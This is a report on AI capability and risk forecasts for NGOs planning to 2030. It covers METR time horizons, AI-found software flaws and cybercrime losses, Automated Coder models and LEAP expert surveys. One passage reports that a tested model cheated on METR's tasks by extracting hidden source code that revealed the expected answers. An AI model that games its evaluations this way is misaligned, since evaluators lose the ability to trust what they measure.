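# AI capability forecasts, uncertain risks before 2030, and how non-governmental organisations can plan

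## What capability forecasts and risk forecasts predict, and why NGOs plan to 2030

A capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will be able to do a stated task or pass a stated test. A risk forecast is a prediction of whether a stated harm involving AI will occur by a stated date. Researchers can check a capability forecast by giving an AI system the task or test. To check a risk forecast, they have to measure the harm, such as deaths or stolen money, and show that AI contributed to it. A risk materialises only when the harm occurs at or above a stated size, not when an AI system becomes able to cause it.

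Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) include charities, campaign groups, aid agencies and non-profit research bodies. Many commit money and staff several years ahead. They now have to do this while forecasters disagree about when AI will gain particular abilities, and disagree much more about what harm will follow.

As of December 2026, AI systems can already complete long technical tasks unaided. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In May, METR put the time horizon of a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 3 hours 6 minutes for software tasks at 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The previous record, less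 than three weeks earlier, was an hour and a half. The best systems now can do at least as well as the Mythos preview did in May. People already dispute whether such systems amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. An article in *Nature* argued in February that they do. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a slightly more demanding definition but calls the question debatable.

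### An example: software flaws and cybercrime losses

In spring 2026, AI became able to find serious flaws in important software faster than its makers could fix them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about fifty partners used Mythos to search their own and other people's code, and found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but reviewers, nearly all of them from independent security firms, examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to deserve the rating.

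The ten thousand flaws are not enough to predict how much money criminals will steal online in 2030, because a flaw does damage only when someone exploits it before users have installed a patch. Patching was slow at first. By 22 May, volunteers and companies had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were only weeks old.

Attackers were not quick to use the new flaws either, at least in the first half of the year. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and could confirm attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such data. He warns that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

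The autumn figures are more worrying. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news story on the company's threat research, that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, against 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. In one case an AI agent found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, and a group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. VulnCheck and Google count exploited flaws differently (Garrity reports 495 for six months alone), so the trend within each series is more useful than any comparison between them.

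Most of the money lost to cybercrime is lost through fraud rather than software flaws. People who complained to the FBI reported losses of $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% in a year, and fraud made up 85% of that, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, came second at $3 billion. Cloned voices and well-researched messages could increase both figures without anyone finding a software flaw.

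*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys people about the future of AI, links capability forecasts to risk forecasts. Experts estimated the losses that victims would report to the FBI in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. An estimate that assumes something else happens is called a conditional forecast. The median estimates were as follows.

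| AI progress to 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The speed of AI progress matters, but knowing it for certain would still leave a great deal of doubt about the harm. The 2031 figure is about 50% higher in the rapid world than in the slow one. But even in the slow world, reported losses more than double from their 2025 level, much as they doubled between 2022 and 2025. In the rapid world, the experts gave a one in four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more, which is $23 billion above their middle estimate. That difference is nearly the same as the difference between the slow and rapid worlds.

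Some of that doubt would remain even after the event. The FBI counts only what victims report to it, so its total also changes when people become more willing to report. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) combined victim surveys with figures for security spending to estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need further safeguards, but the estimate is too uncertain to reveal a change of that size. They conclude that nobody could detect a gradual AI-driven rise directly from existing data. They also leave open whether AI will help defenders enough to reduce the total.

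### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance expects such events to happen about one time in four. The event happening does not by itself make the forecast wrong. Readers can judge the forecaster's accuracy only by checking many of their forecasts to see whether events given a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time.

To forecast when an event will happen, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of years. The median is the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. The 80% interval is the range that the forecaster gives an 80% chance of containing the event, usually with a 10% chance left at each end. Forecasts of advanced AI are almost never symmetrical, so the most likely year usually differs from the median, and the interval usually extends further on one side of the median than the other.

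Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a probability distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord, writing for Forethought in early 2026, used it as his main illustration. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The curve rises steeply to an early peak and then declines over decades, so about 40% of the probability falls between 2027 and 2030 and another 40% is spread over the twenty-odd years after that.

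An organisation that planned for 2028 would be preparing for the event in a year that Kokotajlo himself expected to pass without it. One that planned for arrival by 2030 would have about an even chance of being right. Ord thinks most people who are told "four years" hear something like three to five. He suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole distribution would conclude that AI of this kind might arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. He also divides the distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. A plan that assumed the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

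Ord's own curve for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, which Ord takes to be a system that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the eight years between his median and Kokotajlo's may therefore come from different definitions, and a date for AGI or transformative AI is of little use without its definition.

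In surveys, "median" usually refers to people. The median expert is the one whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are put in order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. That is one person's estimate, or close to it, and it doesn't show how far apart the other answers were.

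The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62%. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. An NGO planning to 2030 needs roughly the product of these figures, about 15%, rather than either one alone. This is an approximation, because multiplying the medians for two questions does not give exactly the median for the combined question.

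### Who makes the forecasts

Expert panels collect estimates from people who study or build AI. The most relevant here is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which supplied the survey figures above. Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and few of them are AI specialists. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock used those tournaments to identify them. Modelling groups such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project base their forecasts on measured trends and explicit assumptions about what drives progress. Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and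 "almost certainly no later than 2030". Governments write scenarios, which describe possible futures, usually without assigning them probabilities.

### Why 2030 keeps coming up

The year 2030 is round and close enough for people to reason about, but nothing in the technology makes it special. Once some surveys had used it, others had a reason to do the same so that readers could compare results. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how severe 24 kinds of harm could become between 2025 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute defines its slow and rapid scenarios by the state of AI in 2030. Many other sets of scenarios also end in that year.

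The 2030 date also suits the way NGOs plan. A four-year strategy that a board adopts this winter ends in December 2030, so an organisation can compare the published forecasts with its own plan without much adjustment. But most of the forecasts also put substantial probability after 2030. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so half of his probability fell later, and Ord gave transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of coming within five years. On either view, an NGO that spends everything on being ready for 2030 has a substantial chance of having no resources left when the largest changes come.

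### Two kinds of NGO

Some NGOs work on AI itself. They research AI safety, press for regulation, or train people to do either. Forecasts affect which danger these NGOs try to prevent and whether a project that takes five years to produce results is worth starting.

A much larger number of NGOs work on something else, but AI affects them anyway. It may harm the people they serve, for example when a scammer uses it to take a pensioner's savings. It may also change their staff's work, reduce their income if donors lose their jobs, or strengthen their opponents. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued that rapid progress would give governments better tools for surveillance and censorship, which human rights groups would notice before most others.

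Risk surveys don't suit this second kind of NGO well. MIT's experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors, none of which is the voluntary sector. Civic and social organisations share a category with hotels, restaurants and repair shops, so a campaign group's rating would mostly reflect how exposed the hospitality trade is. Welfare charities come under health care, and social research bodies under scientific research. More usefully for NGOs, the experts thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments and regulators that oversee them bore most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. An NGO that works on AI can try to influence those developers and governments, but a housing charity mostly has to protect itself and its tenants, for instance by confirming every change of bank details by telephone.

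Both kinds of NGO face the same four decisions: what to work on, whom to hire, how much money to hold in reserve, and when to revise the plan. The first three depend on how much weight the organisation gives to forecasts it cannot check. The fourth depends on what it can observe, and measured capabilities can change within weeks, while official counts of harm can take months to appear. The longest time horizon METR had measured doubled in under three weeks last spring. The FBI published its count of 2025 cybercrime losses on 6 April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*), so an NGO that relies on the official count of harm in 2026 will have to wait until about April 2027.

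## How the arrival of AI capabilities is forecast

Forecasters estimate when an AI capability will arrive by extending a measured trend, modelling what drives the trend, or asking a panel. In 2026, their forecasts for AI that can do nearly all office work ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century. Some of that gap comes from differences in inputs and definitions that a reader can check, and the rest comes from real disagreement.

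### Extending a trend: METR's time horizons

The most widely shared trend is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model is estimated to succeed 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter measure. METR measures task length by paying people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results and uses it to estimate the time horizon.

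METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and some common misreadings of it. The horizon measures difficulty, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

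METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, it had doubled every 131 days on METR's current tasks and every 165 days on its older set, so changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a month. METR added much longer tasks on 20 November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

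Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts for 2030. Suppose that AI can now do a 40-hour task and that the trend continues to the end of 2030. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass 250 working years. At the long-run rate of 196 days (about 6.4 months) per doubling, it would reach about four working years. The faster rate describes recent models better, but there are no 250-year tasks with which to test the forecast.

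The extrapolation assumes steady exponential growth. For AI models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not adopt a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. That is a fair reading of the past, but such a curve also looks exponential in its early stages, so the data cannot rule it out.

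The fit also treats each doubling of task length as an equally large step for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

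Errors in the human times affect the level of the trend more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for those errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

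By the spring, METR was also running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks should help, although METR more often has to guess how long people would take to do them.

Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

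For most NGOs, a more important question is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. The November update included some that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

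Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR-style time horizons and AI's performance in real work is very large. He estimated these horizons for recent models and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's use in their own research. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain, because Naam compares a projection with a measurement and the tasks differ. But the gap would still be wide if the ratios were several times too high, and METR itself found that AI does worse on messier tasks. For a charity, a one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week of a caseworker's job.

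Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score instead of measuring in hours. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. In August, the best score was rising by about 15 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 leads by three points.

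### Modelling the causes: the Automated Coder

To get a date from a trend, forecasters need to know what level the trend must reach. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to base its forecast on time horizons, but it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. In August 2026 its forecasters gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

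*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets out a simple version of the model with three inputs. The first is the speed-up programmers get from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that they work twice as fast with it as without it. The second is how quickly that speed-up grows. A speed-up of 1x would mean no help, so the model uses the excess over 1, which he expected to double every 5 months. The third is the speed-up from an Automated Coder, which he put at 20x.

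The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The general formula is:

months = doubling time × log2((target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
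|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends most on the present speed-up, for which the evidence is poor, and least on the target. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months. The low values for the present speed-up come from a METR experiment that found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high value comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and people may well overrate a tool they use all day. The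 model is especially sensitive to error when the speed-up is close to 1x. Using 1.2x instead of 1.04x moves the date by almost a year, because the gain over 1x is five times as large.

The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys of its staff. They reported a speed-up of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another about seven months later, which implies that the speed-up in excess of 1x doubled every two months. The later model was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two survey results are not directly comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean.

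Experiments could eventually replace these impressions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared the two models with each other rather than with unaided work. The speed-up over unaided work could have risen from 1.1x to 2x, in which case the excess over 1x doubled more than three times, or from 4x to 7.2x, in which case it doubled once.

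The full model adds feedback, since AI that speeds up AI research brings the next AI sooner. The forecasters also ran two other versions, one using time horizons and one using company revenue in place of coding speed-up. All three versions gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. I give this agreement less weight than he does because he chose the inputs himself, and the group admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

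The group's medians for the Automated Coder have moved a long way in a short time.

| Forecaster | Median in December 2025 | Median in April 2026 | Median in August 2026 | 80% interval in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | No forecast | No forecast | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

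New data explain only part of the change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April revision, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland's forecast has stayed later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he allows for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

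The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is more dramatic. It focuses on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2030.

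Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index of test scores, and about 29 since October 2025. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and his colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%.

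This evidence is important, but it does not support precise conclusions. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to attribute to AI. The 80% figure was an acknowledged guess. The forecasters have not worked out why their model missed the change. They also ran several simpler calculations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of the data behind these calculations comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

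All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group made this explicit only in August. Before then, some members had been assuming it, while the group's documents implied the opposite. The November forecasters also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they are calling for one. An NGO that expects regulation or a pause to delay AI would need to set its median later than theirs.

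### Asking a panel: LEAP

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts directly from people. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run monthly surveys until 2028. It launched with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists give probabilities and explain their reasons in writing. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right.

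For Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

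Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

The 2050 median is easy to misquote because it excludes the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including that possibility gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, and moves the median to the late 2050s. The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the differences between experts on the panel.

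The panel expected less demanding milestones much sooner. For eight-hour software tasks at 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are later than METR's trend implies. The horizon METR published in May was just over three hours, less than one and a half doublings short of eight. Closing that gap would take about six months at METR's rate since 2023, or about nine at the long-run rate. The median expert was in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown, or doubting that the trend would hold.

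Panels also revise their forecasts more slowly than modellers. LEAP twice asked its panellists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the panellists who answered both times changed their answers by no more than one level. Slow revision protects a panel from overreacting to one impressive model, but may also make the panel late to notice a real change.

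### The LEAP question that did not ask for a probability

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

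The share of votes a forecaster expects a scenario to get can differ from the probability they give it. One forecaster might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". Another might see a 30% chance of a future so extraordinary that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both could answer 30%, although the first thinks it almost impossible that "rapid" will get the most votes. Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected its report to say what share of the panel the average expert expected to choose each scenario.

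One of the report's authors defended asking panellists to predict other people's answers. This is a recognised technique for questions that no objective test will settle, and it lets researchers reward accuracy. But nobody can recover the panellists' own probabilities from the answers, so an NGO cannot use 28% and 23% as weights to combine the slow and rapid estimates of cybercrime losses into a single figure.

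The scenarios also describe more progress than their names suggest. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Critics objected that the question had no option for less progress than this. The institute replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covers slower futures. It added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

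### Why the dates are so far apart

Company leaders have mostly given earlier dates than the panel. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. He suggested in August 2025 that AI with all human cognitive abilities might be five to ten years away.

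| Forecast | What has to exist | Main condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | None stated | By 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | None stated | 2030 to 2035 |
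| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050 |

Definitions account for some of the difference. LEAP defines AGI as outperforming strong professionals, at the 90th percentile, in every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay its arrival by years. The AI must also be on sale at a tolerable price. A footnote to the institute's summary of Wave 8 instead requires top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

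LEAP's panellists could allow for regulation, war or a collapse in investment, while the AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. The panel also answered six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic, and some members might give earlier dates now.

But none of this explains a gap of more than twenty years. An AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would come close to passing LEAP's performance test as soon as a company put it on sale. Both forecasts could be right only if the company withheld the AI, or its price stayed too high, for two decades. The modellers and the median expert disagree about how fast AI will improve, and especially about whether AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI.

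People close to the industry also disagree about this. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at around 6%. In LEAP's first three surveys, the institute found about as many significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists as chance would produce, so the panel doesn't divide neatly into optimistic insiders and sceptical outsiders. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at leading AI companies, so the surveys can't show much about the views of the people who know most about unreleased systems.

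### Stronger models that the public cannot test

METR adds a model's time horizon to its public chart only once the model is public. It does not test every model, and a test usually takes at least one or two weeks. Anthropic began using its Mythos preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, and METR added it to the chart on 8 May. At the recent rate of growth, the horizon rises by almost half in the ten weeks between first internal use and appearance on the chart.

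Leaving out internal models can change the apparent speed of progress as well as its level. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

Outsiders cannot fully check that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

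LEAP's definition adds a further delay because it requires AGI to be commercially available. A company could use such a system for its own research for a year or more before the system met the definition.

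## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exceptions are company leaders and *AI 2027*, whose forecasts predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have a more mixed record. Very few forecasts of serious harm have reached their target dates, so there is hardly any record of their accuracy.

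### The 2022 tournament

The most careful test of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

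Four of those 38 questions were about AI's results on well-known tests. Three of these tests were MATH, which contains competition problems, MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

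| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They did not underrate new technology in general, because they were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

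Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. An NGO should therefore trust a panel's median forecast over a single expert's, and compare it with a trend line where one exists.

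### Forecasts made since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts, including his own. Todd writes about AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of income scaled to a full year.

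| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
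| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's forecasts were badly wrong on the first two measures. His other three fell within his stated intervals or still could, though his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of this year may prove too high.

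Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and both probably apply to other people. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also expected low test scores to rise by a fixed amount, which led him to forecast too little progress. Low scores tend to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

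Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI companies' revenue grew much faster than expected. They deserve some credit, but not much, because simply assuming no change would have produced the same forecast. Employers also need time to reorganise work around a new tool, so a correct forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about 2030.

### Mathematics: expected around 2054, solved in 2026

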